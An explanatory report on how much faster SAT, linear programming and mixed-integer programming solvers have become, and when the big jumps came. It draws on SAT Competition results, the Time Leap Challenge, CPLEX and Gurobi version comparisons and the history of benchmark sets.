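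These counts don't convert into a speed-up factor, because the old solvers never finish most of the problems. PAR-2 comes closest. The released running times give PAR-2 scores on the 2022 set of about 8,980 seconds for Chaff, 5,780 for MiniSat (2008) and 3,560 for Kissat-MAB. But PAR-2 can't exceed 10,000 seconds here, however badly a solver does, so the 2.5-fold improvement from Chaff to Kissat-MAB is a poor guide to how much faster the newer solvers are on a typical problem.

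The counts reflect reliability as well as speed. On the 2022 set, for instance, the 2003 solver Siege ended 102 of its 400 runs without an answer for some reason other than the time limit.

### Chaff's lead depends on the problem set

Chaff is usually credited with starting the modern era of SAT solving, and results on the 2002 problems support that. Chaff solves 32 of them, compared with 3 for Grasp and 2 for Boehm1, which won the first competition in 1992. On the 2020 set, however, Chaff and Boehm1 tie at 24. On the 2021 set, Boehm1 leads 57 to 51 and solves three problems that no other solver in the released comparison can solve. Those two sets alone would suggest that SAT solving made no progress between 1992 and 2001.

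But Chaff still leads Boehm1 on other recent sets. It solves more than three times as many problems on the 2022 set, and Biere and colleagues found that it also leads by 87 to 51 on a set from 2023. They later ran the winners on the competition's much larger 2022 anniversary track, where Chaff solves 1,715 of the 5,355 problems and Boehm1 solves 831. The best explanation for the tie on the 2020 set is that its problems are so hard. Both solvers fail on 94% of them, so the result depends on the few that happen to suit one or the other.

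The 2002 set can no longer show much progress among the newest solvers, because Maple (2019) and the three Kissat versions all solve exactly 80 of its 100 problems. Jumps are easiest to see on problems that were hard but not hopeless for the solvers of the time, and no single set meets that condition for all thirty years.

The year a method was invented may not be the year solvers got much faster. Grasp introduced CDCL, probably the most important idea in the field, yet it solves fewer problems than the older Boehm1 on four of the six sets. The big gain came about five years later with Chaff, which made propagation and choosing guesses fast enough for CDCL to be practical on large problems. If a research tool had arrived in those five years, people could easily have credited it with the gain.

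### The jump around 2005

Biere and colleagues identify a major jump around 2006, when preprocessing came in. The combination of SatELite and MiniSat won the 2005 competition by a big margin. The jump appears on all six problem sets. In the released data, the best solver of 2005 solves between 25% and 160% more problems than the best earlier one, depending on the set.

The size of the jump is less certain, because the strongest earlier competitor is missing. According to *Winners of the SAT Competition from 2002*, a web page on how the Museum's predecessor chose its solvers, a program called Forklift came first in 2003 and 2004, but nobody could obtain a copy. BerkMin, Forklift's predecessor, replaces it for 2003, and a version of zChaff, Chaff's successor, replaces it for 2004. Part of the gain measured in 2005 may therefore have come earlier, with Forklift.

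According to the same page, the comparison uses Limmat instead of zChaff for 2002 because the surviving version of zChaff from that year gave wrong answers. SAT Competition's *SAT2002 competition news* named zChaff the best complete solver on industrial problems, while Limmat won the award for satisfiable industrial problems. The substitution matters less because the Museum also includes Chaff itself.

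Preprocessing also probably didn't cause most of the jump. MiniSat (2005) solves 711 of the 2,000 problems without the SatELite preprocessor and 704 with it. The combination is ahead by 13 problems on the 2022 set but behind by 23 on the 2021 set. The comparison isn't clean, because the two entries may contain different versions of MiniSat. Still, plain MiniSat improved on BerkMin by almost the same amount as the combination did, so most of the gain probably came from MiniSat's own improvements. One of these shortened each recorded clause by removing conditions that the others made redundant.

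Preprocessing may have contributed more in 2008, when MiniSat's developers built it into the solver. That version solves 25% more problems than the 2006 version. But between the two versions, RSat introduced better restarts and its way of reusing values, and Biere and colleagues note that other solvers then adopted them. The 2008 gain therefore also has more than one possible cause.

### The later jump has no fixed date

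Biere and colleagues call the second jump, which falls in either 2016 or 2019, "inconsistent", and they also see a minor improvement in 2020. They attribute the jump to a combination of local search, periodic resetting of the variables' values, and more aggressive variable elimination.

The date of the earlier improvement depends on the problem set. The 2016 winner solves 14% more problems than the 2015 winner on the 2019 set and 19% more on the 2020 set, but slightly fewer on the 2002 and 2011 sets. On the 2011 set, the rise comes in 2017. The date of the later improvement depends on which solvers one includes. CaDiCaL came second in 2019, so a record of winners alone shows the effect of its techniques in 2020, when Kissat won with them.

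Solver behaviour seems to have changed in 2016. Biere and colleagues measured how similar the solvers' running times were across the 2,000 problems, and the solvers fell into three main groups: those from before preprocessing, those from its introduction until 2016, and those from 2016 on. The 2016 winner alternated between two styles of search, one better at finding solutions and one better at proving that none exist. A change like this can make solvers behave differently on many problems without raising the total number solved by much.

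Whether progress sped up in these years depends on the collection of problems. On the six sets together, the number of problems that the best solver could solve grew by about 1.8% a year from 2008 to 2014 and by 5.0% a year from 2014 to 2020, which looks like an acceleration. On the anniversary collection that Biere and colleagues used, it grew by 2.3% a year in the first period and 1.9% in the second.

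Of the 2,000 problems in the six sets, 1,600 come from 2019 or later, while the anniversary problems cover the competition's whole history. Solvers may have improved mainly on the kinds of problems in recent competitions. I would therefore count the later improvement as real, but not as a break with a well-established date.

The anniversary results support part of the explanation for Kissat's gain. Kissat solves 183 more problems than the 2019 winner, and 153 of those are formulas that have a solution. One would expect this from local search and target phases, which help find solutions but do little to prove that none exist. Switching off each technique in turn would provide stronger evidence.

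A third possible jump, in 2023, shows how misleading results on a single set of problems can be. That year's winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, solved 285 of the 2023 problems, while the 2022 winner solved 232. Much of the gain came from bounded variable addition, which reverses SatELite's trick by adding a variable when doing so reduces the number of clauses. But on the 2022 problems the new winner solved 272, fewer than Kissat (2020). Competitors must submit problems of their own, and in a 2024 talk Biere and colleagues ask whether this "bring your own benchmarks" rule caused a large bias, with many teams betting on the same kind of problem. Some of the progress since then is more general. A newer Kissat shown in the same talk solved 290 of the 2023 problems and 301 of the 2022 ones.

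### How often do jumps happen?

Biere and colleagues estimate that a jump "arguably" occurs every three to five years, which implies six to ten jumps over thirty years. They name only two and don't say how large a gain counts as a jump. They describe yearly improvement between jumps as mostly rather slow.

For a rough check using the combined totals, we can define a jump as a solver solving at least 20% more of the 2,000 problems than any earlier solver in the released data. By that definition, Chaff made a jump in 2001, BerkMin in 2003, and MiniSat in both 2005 and 2008, and no solver has made one since. Lowering the threshold to 7% adds jumps in 2016, 2019 and 2020. The seven jumps average about one every three years from 2001, but none came between 2008 and 2016.

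A percentage threshold gets harder to reach as the number of solved problems rises, because the remaining problems are the hardest. Even so, the estimate of three to five years seems to be a loose impression of the curves.

### The Time Leap Challenge

The Time Leap Challenge of Fichte and colleagues, with its 1999 and 2019 computers, asked whether twenty years of better algorithms had helped more than twenty years of better hardware. One team consisted of old solvers on the new computer, with processors running at up to 3 GHz. The other consisted of new solvers on the old one, with a 467 MHz processor. Every solver could use 512 MB of memory. The results for the two teams and two solvers from the years between, out of 200 problems, were:

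| Solver | Solver's year | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| Siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| MiniSat | 2008 | 84 | 178 |
| Lingeling | 2013 | 87 | 186 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The old solvers (Grasp, zChaff and Siege) solved an average of 80 problems on the new computer, while the new ones (Glucose, CaDiCaL and MapleSat19) solved an average of 94 on the old computer. Each group solved 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

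The intermediate solvers better show when progress happened. On the 2019 computer, the number of problems solved rises from 93 with the 2003 solver to 178 with the 2008 solver, then by only 17 over the next eleven years. Some of that slowdown must come from the test having only 200 problems. But the Museum's data also show that the largest gains after Chaff came before 2009.

The experiment also included three solvers written by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, so methods can be compared with the programmer held constant. On the 2019 computer, his DPLL program solved 4 problems without a preprocessor and 45 with one, while his CDCL program solved 98 without and 104 with. Preprocessing helped DPLL, the older method, a lot but CDCL only slightly, which is another reason to doubt that it explains most of the jump in 2005. Knuth wrote his CDCL program long after Chaff, so its lead over his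 DPLL program reflects later ideas as well as Grasp's.

Biere and colleagues call the experiment "bogus" because it counted wrong answers as solved problems. On one problem, zChaff and Grasp both return the wrong answer, that a solution exists, while all the other solvers return that there is none. zChaff does so within 0.1 seconds and without making any guesses. Biere and colleagues found further contradictions, seven in the runs on old hardware and nine in those on new hardware.

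The criticism is fair, since Fichte and colleagues state that they did not check whether the answers were correct. Grasp's results also look odd. On a vastly faster computer, it solved only three more problems, while Siege solved 56 more. Either many instant wrong answers or a sharp divide between easy and impossible problems would produce that pattern.

According to Biere and colleagues, Fichte and colleagues promised that an extended version of the paper would deal with the errors. The table above gives the uncorrected counts. Biere and colleagues argue that correcting them would make the new solvers look much better. That would strengthen the conclusion that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware, but the exact margin in the table isn't reliable.

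### Has there been a breakthrough since Chaff?

Biere and colleagues built the Museum partly to answer the claim that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in close to two decades. They attribute the claim to Marques-Silva, in a 2019 talk, and to Sakallah, at a 2023 seminar. These two invented CDCL, so they might set a high bar for a breakthrough.

If the claim is about performance, the Museum's results show that it is false. BerkMin (2003) solves 414 of the 2,000 problems, and the 2022 winner solves 1,433. Solvers made half of that gain by 2008 and the other half over the next fourteen years. The claim could still be true if a breakthrough means a new search method as important as CDCL, because all the later winners use CDCL. Biere and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell which of the many added techniques are useful.

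After a reviewer raised the point, they acknowledged that all of them take part in the SAT Competition or help to organise it, and that showing progress serves their interests. Biere wrote or co-wrote several of the winning solvers, including Lingeling and Kissat, and co-authored the paper behind SatELite. The solvers, patches and log files are public, so the comparison is easy to check.

A more serious problem is that developers tune their solvers on past competition problems. The 2022 winner was based on the 2021 winner. It beats that solver 290 to 284 on the 2021 problems, which its developers had seen, but loses 281 to 284 on the 2022 problems, which neither team had seen. These differences are about as large as many of the yearly gains. Tuning can't explain the whole record, however, because newer solvers also do better on the 2011 problems.

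The best evidence for the sceptics comes from incremental solving. Many applications call a SAT solver repeatedly on slightly changed versions of a formula, keeping the recorded clauses between calls, whereas a competition entry solves each problem once, from scratch. Stepan Kochemazov, Alexey Ignatiev and Marques-Silva compared the winners from 2016 to 2020 with MiniSat on MaxSAT problems, which aim to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Biere and colleagues report that the study found no improvement over MiniSat except on two families of problems.

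A likely reason is that repeated calls are often short, so elaborate simplification has little chance to save time. Eliminating a variable can also cause trouble if the next version of the formula needs it again.

Results from other applications are more favourable. Bruno Dutertre tested solvers on problems about computer arithmetic and found gains over MiniSat, but the ranking differed from the competition's, and the solver that placed second there came seventh in his tests. Biere and two colleagues found that CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin at finding a formula's backbone, the variables that have the same value in every solution. This task also takes many repeated solver calls. The improvement since MiniSat therefore depends on the application, and a jump in the competition record may bring some users no benefit.

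## How much faster have linear and integer programming solvers become, and in which years did they jump?

Integer programming has one jump that is much easier to date than those in SAT solving, where the date can depend on the problem set. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that a new version of CPLEX, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, was more than ten times as fast in 1998 as the version before it, and explains where the speed came from. Bixby created CPLEX and later co-founded a competitor, Gurobi, so much of the early record comes from someone who sold the solvers.

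### Branch and bound

The workshop from the first chapter has 24 hours of labour and 6 panels of wood for desks (6 hours, 1 panel, earning 5) and cabinets (4 hours, 2 panels, earning 4). Branch and bound finds the best whole-number plan like this:

1. The solver ignores the whole-number rule and solves the LP. The answer is 3 desks and 1.5 cabinets, which earns 21. No whole-number plan can earn more, so 21 is an upper bound.
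2. It splits on the number of cabinets. With at least 2 cabinets, the best LP plan is 2 desks and 2 cabinets, which earns 18. These are whole numbers, so the solver stores the plan as its best so far and has finished with this case.
3. With at most 1 cabinet, the best LP plan is 3⅓ desks and 1 cabinet, which earns 20.67. A whole-number plan better than 18 could still exist here, so the solver splits again, this time on the number of desks.
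4. With at least 4 desks, the best plan is 4 desks and no cabinets, which earns 20. This replaces the stored plan.
5. The case with at most 3 desks remains. Every whole-number plan earns a whole amount, so no plan with at most 1 cabinet can earn more than 20. The solver drops the case without solving its LP.

Solving four LPs is enough to prove that 20 is the best possible result. In a large problem, dropping one case early can avoid millions of later ones. The running time is roughly the number of cases multiplied by the time per LP, and solver developers have worked to reduce both.

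### What the other components save

Presolve simplifies the problem before the search begins. Bixby (2017), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, describes a customer's model with only 51 variables on which branch and bound made no progress in 1.4 days and 32 million cases. He illustrates the difficulty with a small example in which x and y can be any whole numbers, positive or negative, and the task is to maximize x + y while 2x + 2y is at most 1. The LP answer has x + y = 0.5. Splitting on x never ends the search, because y can always shift to bring the sum back to 0.5. Presolve divides the constraint by 2, which limits x + y to at most 0.5. Since x + y must be a whole number, presolve can lower that limit to 0, which solves the problem immediately.

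A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra constraint that removes fractional plans without removing any whole-number ones. In the workshop, adding an eighth of the labour constraint to a quarter of the wood constraint shows that desks plus cabinets can't exceed 4.5, so a whole-number plan can contain at most 4 pieces of furniture. With that cut, the LP answer is 4 desks and no cabinets, so the solver doesn't need to branch. Ralph Gomory published general methods for deriving cuts in 1958 and 1960.

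A branching rule decides which variable to split on. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes several. The simplest picks the variable whose value is farthest from a whole number, such as 1.5. Strong branching tests several candidates and picks the one that seems to improve the bound most, which takes more time at each split but leads to fewer cases. Many solvers use strong branching until they have enough data on a variable, then rely on how much earlier splits on it helped.

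Heuristics search for good whole-number plans without proving that they are the best. Rounding 1.5 cabinets down to 1 immediately gives a plan that earns 19. The solver can then discard the case with at least 2 cabinets as soon as it computes the bound of 18. A good plan without a proof is enough for many users.

Together, these components can almost eliminate the search. On a supply-chain scheduling problem from Bixby's slides, CPLEX 5.0 (1997) searched 489,870 cases. CPLEX 11.0 (2007) added 215 cuts and reached the same answer after 12 cases.

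It is harder to tell which component matters most. According to Huang and colleagues, Bixby and Edward Rothberg switched off one type of cut at a time in 2007, and removing Gomory's mixed-integer cuts, the oldest type, slowed the solver most. Huang and colleagues also cite a 2013 analysis of CPLEX by Tobias Achterberg and Roland Wunderling, which found that presolve helped substantially, while some cuts helped on most problems and others only on particular kinds of model. Koch and colleagues warn that such tests are difficult to interpret, because the remaining components often make up for part of the missing one's effect, and some components help more together than their separate gains suggest. For example, one presolve step may remove a few variables, which lets another step remove more.

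### Two ways to solve an LP

The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, moves from corner to corner along the edges of the region of allowed plans until no neighbouring corner is better. In the workshop, it could start with no furniture, move to 4 desks, and finish at 3 desks and 1.5 cabinets. Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, move through the middle of the region instead. Narendra Karmarkar published the first practical one in 1984. They usually take far fewer steps on large problems, but each step requires solving a big system of equations. Branch and bound mostly uses the dual simplex method, a variant of simplex that can continue from the previous LP's answer after a split adds a constraint. Interior-point methods can't easily do this.

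### The best solvers of 2001 and 2020

No solver is fastest on every problem. When researchers tested the three leading commercial solvers around 2010, their average times were about equal, but their times on a single problem could differ by a factor of 1,000. Koch and colleagues therefore compared generations of solvers, using the fastest result by any solver in each generation on each problem.

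The old solvers were CPLEX 7.0 (2000) and Xpress 14.10 (2002), plus MOSEK 3.2 (2003) for LPs only. The new ones were CPLEX 12.10 (2019), Gurobi 9.0 (2020) and Xpress 8.11 (2020), plus the Chinese solver COPT and newer versions of MOSEK for LPs only. All ran with default settings on the same modern eight-core computer. The test set had 60 LPs and 339 MIPs, mostly from public benchmark collections. Koch and colleagues left out problems that were too quick to time and MIPs that the new solvers couldn't solve within six hours.

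To measure the speedup from hardware separately, they ran an unchanged part of CPLEX 7.0 on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the modern machine. The average time on 16 problems fell about 20-fold, from 1,146 seconds to 56. The yearly rates below are calculated as if each gain came evenly over twenty years.

| Source of the gain | Speed-up, 2001–2020 | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 20 | 16% |
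| LP algorithms | 9 | 12% |
| MIP algorithms | 50 | 22% |
| LP, hardware and algorithms | 180 | 30% |
| MIP, hardware and algorithms | 1,000 | 41% |

The algorithmic factors come from the 56 LPs and 105 MIPs that both generations of solvers solved within 24 hours. Koch and colleagues think these factors considerably understate progress, because every old solver failed to solve the same 149 of the 240 problems in the 2017 benchmark set within a day. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on those 149 problems and solved 123 of them in under ten minutes. Koch and colleagues report these problems separately instead of converting them into a speed-up.

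The new solvers are also more consistent. When Koch and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each problem, which doesn't change the mathematics, the size of the search varied about half as much with the new solvers as with the old ones.

Other features of the study probably exaggerate the gain. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that vendors had tuned their recent solvers on some of the test problems. The new MIP solvers could also use eight cores, while the old ones could use only one. That counts as better implementation on the same machine, but it was worth programming only because processors had gained cores. The new generation also got six runs at each MIP, because three solvers each ran with one thread and with up to eight, while the old generation got two single-threaded runs. Picking the fastest of six runs helps even if no individual solver has improved. One co-author, Timo Berthold,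 works for FICO, which sells Xpress.

Speedups on individual MIPs varied widely around the average of 50. Old and new solvers both took about two seconds on one MIP, while the new solvers took no more than one second on some that had taken the old ones up to 6,000. The new solvers solved 25 of the 339 MIPs without branching, compared with 2 for the old ones. Five problems from the 2003 collection remained unsolved. One of them, dano3mip, is a minimization problem whose best known solution has a value of 665.6. The LP gives a lower bound of 576.2, and in tests with a 2022 version of Gurobi, Koch and colleagues could raise that bound only to about 578.

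### CPLEX version by version

The best source for dating the jumps is a test that Bixby ran in late 2007. He ran twelve versions of CPLEX, from 1.2 (1991) to 11.0 (2007), on 1,892 models he had selected from a library of academic and industrial problems. He recompiled every version for the same type of machine, so better compilers can't explain the differences. Each run had a limit of 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. For each pair of consecutive versions, he averaged the speed-ups on the models that at least one of the two had solved.

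Every new version was significantly faster than the one before, except arguably 6.0. Version 2.1 was about 3.1 times as fast as 1.2. Version 3.0 (1994) brought a further gain of nearly 5.5 times, which Bixby attributes to the maturing of the dual simplex method. This was an LP improvement, but it also sped up MIP because branch and bound solves an LP for each case. Version 6.5 (1998) brought by far the biggest gain, more than ten times. All the speed-ups multiply to about 29,500, so the other eight steps must have averaged about 1.9 times each.

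### The backlog behind the 1998 jump

Commercial MIP solvers had used largely the same search methods since the 1970s. Bixby credits their speedup over that period entirely to faster machines and better LP algorithms. Meanwhile, researchers had published decades of work on cuts, presolve and branching.

Researchers had also shown that the ideas worked on practical problems. In 1983, Harlan Crowder, Ellis Johnson and Manfred Padberg modified a commercial solver to use cuts and presolve, and solved real problems that had seemed intractable. Tony Van Roy and Laurence Wolsey did the same with another commercial solver in 1987. Around 1991, Georgia Tech released MINTO, the first general-purpose MIP solver to use cuts systematically. None of this led vendors to change their methods much. Bixby thinks the success of the 1970s solvers held the field back, because they were useful enough to dominate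 it and led people to expect too much of a primitive technology.

For version 6.5, the CPLEX team implemented as many ideas from this backlog as it could. Bixby's list of features in the new generation of MIP solvers includes nine kinds of cuts, twelve heuristics that the solver tries at the start, and many small presolve tricks. Some of the cuts dated back to Gomory's work in the 1950s.

Direct comparisons of versions released years apart also show the jump. Koch and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Bixby and four co-authors, in which CPLEX 8.0 (2002) was about 12 times as fast as CPLEX 5.0 (1997) on 758 models. On models that had taken CPLEX 5.0 more than 27 hours, CPLEX 8.0 was 528 times as fast on average. Achterberg and Wunderling compared CPLEX 8.0 with CPLEX 12.5 (2012) on 2,928 models and found the newer version 4.71 times as fast. Speed therefore grew by an average of about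 64% a year in the five years around the jump and about 17% a year in the following ten. According to *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, researchers were routinely solving real MIPs with thousands of variables to proven optimality by the end of the 1990s.

This jump is large and well dated, with a documented mechanism, but Bixby doesn't credit it to any new research tool. It happened mainly because a team spent the time to program ideas that already existed. Better LP algorithms and a large library of test models may have made the work more worthwhile, although neither was new in 1998. A tool that made programming much faster could cause a similar jump in a field with many unused ideas, but the gains would end once developers had used them up.

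The later record is consistent with a one-time jump in 1998 rather than a lasting increase in the rate of improvement. Excluding that tenfold step, Bixby's CPLEX versions improved by about 65% a year from 1991 to 2007. His later figures for Gurobi, calculated in the same way, imply 65% to 70% a year from 2009 to 2016. The comparison is rough because the solvers and test models differ.

### Why multiplied speed-ups get so large

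A gain of 65% a year is three times the 22% that Koch and colleagues found, and much of the difference comes from multiplying the gains of successive versions. An invented example with two problems and a time limit of 10,000 seconds shows how this works:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 1,000 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Problem B | timeout | timeout | 100 seconds |

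From version 1 to version 2 the speed-up is 100, measured on problem A alone because neither version solves B. From version 2 to version 3, A is no faster and B is at least 100 times faster, so the geometric mean is 10. Multiplying the two steps gives 1,000. Comparing versions 1 and 3 directly gives only 100, because each problem is 100 times faster if a timeout is counted as 10,000 seconds. The multiplied figure is correct only if version 1 would have needed a million seconds to solve B, which nobody has checked.

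Direct comparisons of real solvers also show a much smaller speed-up than multiplied totals do. Koch and colleagues report that Andrea Lodi compared CPLEX 1.2 directly with CPLEX 11.0 on 1,734 models and found an average speed-up of 67.9. Bixby's multiplied total for the same two versions is about 29,500. The two figures seem to come from closely related tests, since both tests used a 30,000-second limit and about the same number of models.

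Lodi's figure is almost certainly too low. CPLEX 1.2 solved 15.0% of the models within the time limit and CPLEX 11.0 solved 67.1%, so for most of the newly solved models, the time recorded for CPLEX 1.2 is just the limit. Bixby's figure avoids some of this problem but depends on the step-by-step method, which leaves out a model until one of the two versions being compared can solve it. The true average probably lies between these two figures, which are very far apart.

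The published comparisons give these yearly rates:

| Comparison | Years | Speed-up | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX on LPs | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 66% |
| Best LP solvers | 2001–2020 | 9 | 12% |
| CPLEX on MIPs, versions multiplied | 1991–2007 | 29,500 | 90% |
| CPLEX on MIPs, direct | 1991–2007 | 67.9 | 30% |
| CPLEX on MIPs, direct | 1997–2002 | 12 | 64% |
| CPLEX on MIPs, direct | 2002–2012 | 4.71 | 17% |
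| Gurobi on MIPs, versions multiplied | 2009–2016 | 43.2 | 65–70% |
| Best MIP solvers | 2001–2020 | 50 | 22% |

The direct comparisons are better for estimating ordinary progress, though they understate the gains on problems that old solvers never finished. The multiplied figures are useful for finding the largest steps. The method alone can't easily explain a tenfold gain between two consecutive versions, because it gives a gain of about 1.9 times for a typical step.

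### A trillionfold speed-up?

Mittelmann puts the historical speed-up of MIP at one trillion but gives no derivation. Multiplying Bixby's gains of 29,500 for CPLEX and 43.2 for Gurobi gives an algorithmic speed-up of roughly 1.3 million since 1991. Bixby adds that a modern solver on a 1991 computer would be about 300 times as fast as a 1991 solver on a modern computer. This implies that machines became about 4,300 times faster, for a total speed-up of about 5.6 billion. Mittelmann's figure is nearly 180 times as large.

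More generous assumptions about hardware don't close the gap to a trillion. Bixby's earlier LP study put the hardware gain at 1,600-fold between 1988 and 2004, and Koch and colleagues measured another 20-fold between 2001 and 2020. Multiplying these gives 32,000, which counts 2001 to 2004 twice. Multiplying that by the 1.3 million-fold gain from algorithms gives about 42 billion, or one twenty-fourth of a trillion.

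Direct comparisons give a much smaller speedup. Multiplying Lodi's 67.9 by Koch and colleagues' 50 gives about 3,400, again with some years counted twice. Multiplying that by the generous hardware figure gives about 110 million. Published averages don't support a trillionfold speedup as a typical gain, though it might describe problems that were hopeless in 1991 and are easy now.

Another famous figure is the 43 million behind the 2010 claim by the US President's advisory council. It comes from a single LP, a production planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. Bixby solved it with three versions of CPLEX on the same 2 GHz computer:

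| Version | Time | Speed-up since 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.0 (1988) | 29.8 days | 1 |
| CPLEX 5.0 (1997) | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| CPLEX 9.0 (2003) | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

The council multiplied an algorithmic gain of about 43,000 by a hardware gain of about 1,000. The algorithmic gain was measured by running the 1988 version to completion, which took a month. But it is 13 times the average LP gain of 3,300 that Bixby reports for 1988 to 2004. The planning model is very large, and large models gained most. Across 677 LPs that Bixby studied, the average gain from 1997 to 2001 was 2.3 times, while models with more than 500,000 constraints gained more than 20 times. The planning model shows what better algorithms can do for a large LP, but it is a poor guide to the gain on an average one.

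### LP sped up and then slowed down

According to Bixby, CPLEX became 3,300 times faster at solving linear programs (LPs) between 1988 and 2004, not counting hardware gains. For each model, he counted the fastest of three methods: interior-point and two forms of simplex. In the mid-1980s, many people had thought that LP software was fully mature.

The rapid progress began with a new method in Karmarkar's 1984 paper, which led to practical interior-point solvers. The paper also revived interest in the simplex method, which unexpectedly kept pace. Bixby describes a very active period around 1990, with faster ways of choosing the next corner in the simplex method and much better handling of large models in which most coefficients are zero.

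Major theoretical advances did not reliably make solvers faster. In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan used the ellipsoid method to prove that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, which would count as a huge step in the MIT survey of algorithms. But *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) notes that no implementation of the method has performed satisfactorily in practice.

The rapid progress didn't last. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard LP algorithms had seen essentially no improvement since 2004, and he still reported little progress in his 2017 slides. The slowdown may have begun earlier, since the 2.3-fold gain from 1997 to 2001 averages only 23% a year.

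The ninefold gain that Koch and colleagues measured doesn't contradict him, because their comparison starts before 2004 and the later gains came largely from better preprocessing, faster matrix routines and interior-point methods that use several cores. They found that a given algorithm in a given solver often hadn't become faster, although the best choice in 2020 was faster than the best in 2001. They also describe theoretical progress as quite limited. Methods for graphics processors have since improved results on some very large LPs.

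Compilers and benchmark collections continued to improve after 2004, but LP progress didn't return to its earlier rate. This counts against the idea that better tools sustain the pace of progress. The slowdown more likely happened because developers had used up most of the gains from interior-point methods and the simplex revival.

Slow LPs can also hold back MIP. Bixby estimates that difficult LPs block about 2% of real MIPs. In one scheduling model from his slides, the first LP took 18 hours, and the solver needed 92 days to work through 1,710 cases. Better cuts or branching would not have sped up that first LP.

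### MIP progress up to 2026

For the years after 2007, the most detailed figures come from vendors. Bixby gives these gains for Gurobi, which had about the same speed as CPLEX 11.0 when it first appeared in 2009:

| New version of Gurobi | Speed-up over the previous version |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 6.0 | 1.9 |
| 7.0 | 2.5 |

None of these steps is close to the tenfold gain of 1998, but the exact figures aren't reliable. The slides put the total gain from version 1.0 to 5.0 at 9.3 times, whereas Bixby's 2012 paper gives 16.2 times for the same versions. Vendors' figures depend on which models they test and how they average the results, even when the same person reports the figures.

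Gurobi had to retract a comparison with its rivals in 2018. As Mittelmann recounts, the company claimed at a conference that its solver was 2.69 times as fast as CPLEX and 5.51 times as fast as Xpress, and attributed the test to him. Gurobi had itself picked 99 of the 240 benchmark problems for the test. It apologised, but IBM and FICO, which own CPLEX and Xpress, asked Mittelmann to remove their solvers from all his benchmarks, and he dropped Gurobi as well. The field lost its best independent comparison of the solvers with the longest records.

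In the latest Mittelmann results that Huang and colleagues describe, the three fastest MIP solvers are COPT, from the Chinese company Cardinal Operations, and Huawei's OptVerse and TAYLOR. COPT has supported MIP only since 2021, so newcomers can catch up quickly. But a ranking doesn't measure how much faster the best solver has become, and it can't show that new solvers have overtaken older ones that didn't take part. Alibaba's MindOpt, another strong newcomer, withdrew from public benchmarks in December 2024.

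MIP solvers have continued to improve. Clautiaux and Ljubić (2025) write in *Last fifty years of integer linear programming* that today's solvers can find optimal solutions within seconds to problems that were out of reach a decade ago. Vendors have continued to release new versions, and the open-source solver SCIP reached version 10.0 in November 2025 (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025, *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*). But there seems to be no comparison like Koch and colleagues' for solvers released since 2020, so a recent change in the yearly rate of improvement could have gone unnoticed.

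Koch and colleagues expected further improvement but saw signs of diminishing returns. Each new idea helps with a smaller share of problems, and more computing time helps with few of the remaining ones. Only 14 of their mixed-integer programs took the old solvers between two and 24 hours. On the rest, the old solvers either finished sooner or failed to finish within a day, so making them several times faster would have let them solve few additional problems.

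## Did benchmark sets and competitions speed up solvers?

Benchmark sets and competitions have made solvers more reliable and much easier to compare. It is harder to tell whether they also sped up progress, partly because most records begin at about the same time as the benchmarks.

### What shared tests made possible

In the early 1980s, developers often had to get real linear programs for testing from colleagues. David Gay, who started the Netlib collection, received four of its problems on a tape from another researcher. Netlib's *LP/DATA README* lists 98 problems, including models of an oil refinery, a forest and an airline's schedule. Anyone could request them by e-mail in a common format, along with optimal values for checking a solver's answers. An early table of Netlib results uses the May 1985 version of the MINOS solver, so the collection probably dates from about that year.

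A challenge held in 1992 and 1993 by DIMACS, an American research centre, gave SAT researchers a common file format. The format numbers the variables and uses a minus sign for "not". If Ann is 1 and Dee is 4, the clause "not Ann, or not Dee" becomes "-1 -4 0", where the 0 marks the end of the clause. Once everyone used this format, any solver could read any formula.

*A Test Set of Real-World Mixed Integer Programming Problems* (Bixby, Boyd and Indovina, 1991) introduced the MIP library now called MIPLIB. New editions followed in 1992, 1996, 2003, 2010 and 2017. *MIPLIB 2010* was the first to include scripts for running the tests in a standard way and a program for checking solutions. For the latest edition, *MIPLIB 2017* (Gleixner, Hendel and colleagues, 2019) used a data-driven process to choose 1,065 of 5,721 candidate problems, including 240 for benchmarking. The next edition was due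 in 2024, according to a mailing-list post (DMANET, *Reminder*, 2024), but Mittelmann still listed it as coming soon in March 2026.

The SAT Competition began as a contest in Paderborn in 1992 and has taken place almost every year since 2002. *The SAT2002 Competition* (Simon, Le Berre and Hirsch, 2002) reports that the event that year included about 30 solvers and 2,300 problems. The runs used more than two years of processor time, and few developers could have run a test that large on their own.

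Mittelmann says in *Latest Progress in Optimization Software* that he started his public benchmarks in about 1998. They gave users regular comparisons of solvers by someone who didn't sell one.

The table sets each start date against the next large jumps in the corresponding record.

| Tool | Start | Next large jumps | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netlib LP set | About 1985 | Rapid LP gains around 1990 | About 5 years |
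| MIPLIB | 1991 | CPLEX 3.0 (1994), CPLEX 6.5 (1998) | 3 and 7 years |
| DIMACS format | 1993 | Chaff (2001) | 8 years |
| Mittelmann's benchmarks | About 1998 | CPLEX 6.5 (1998) | Less than a year |
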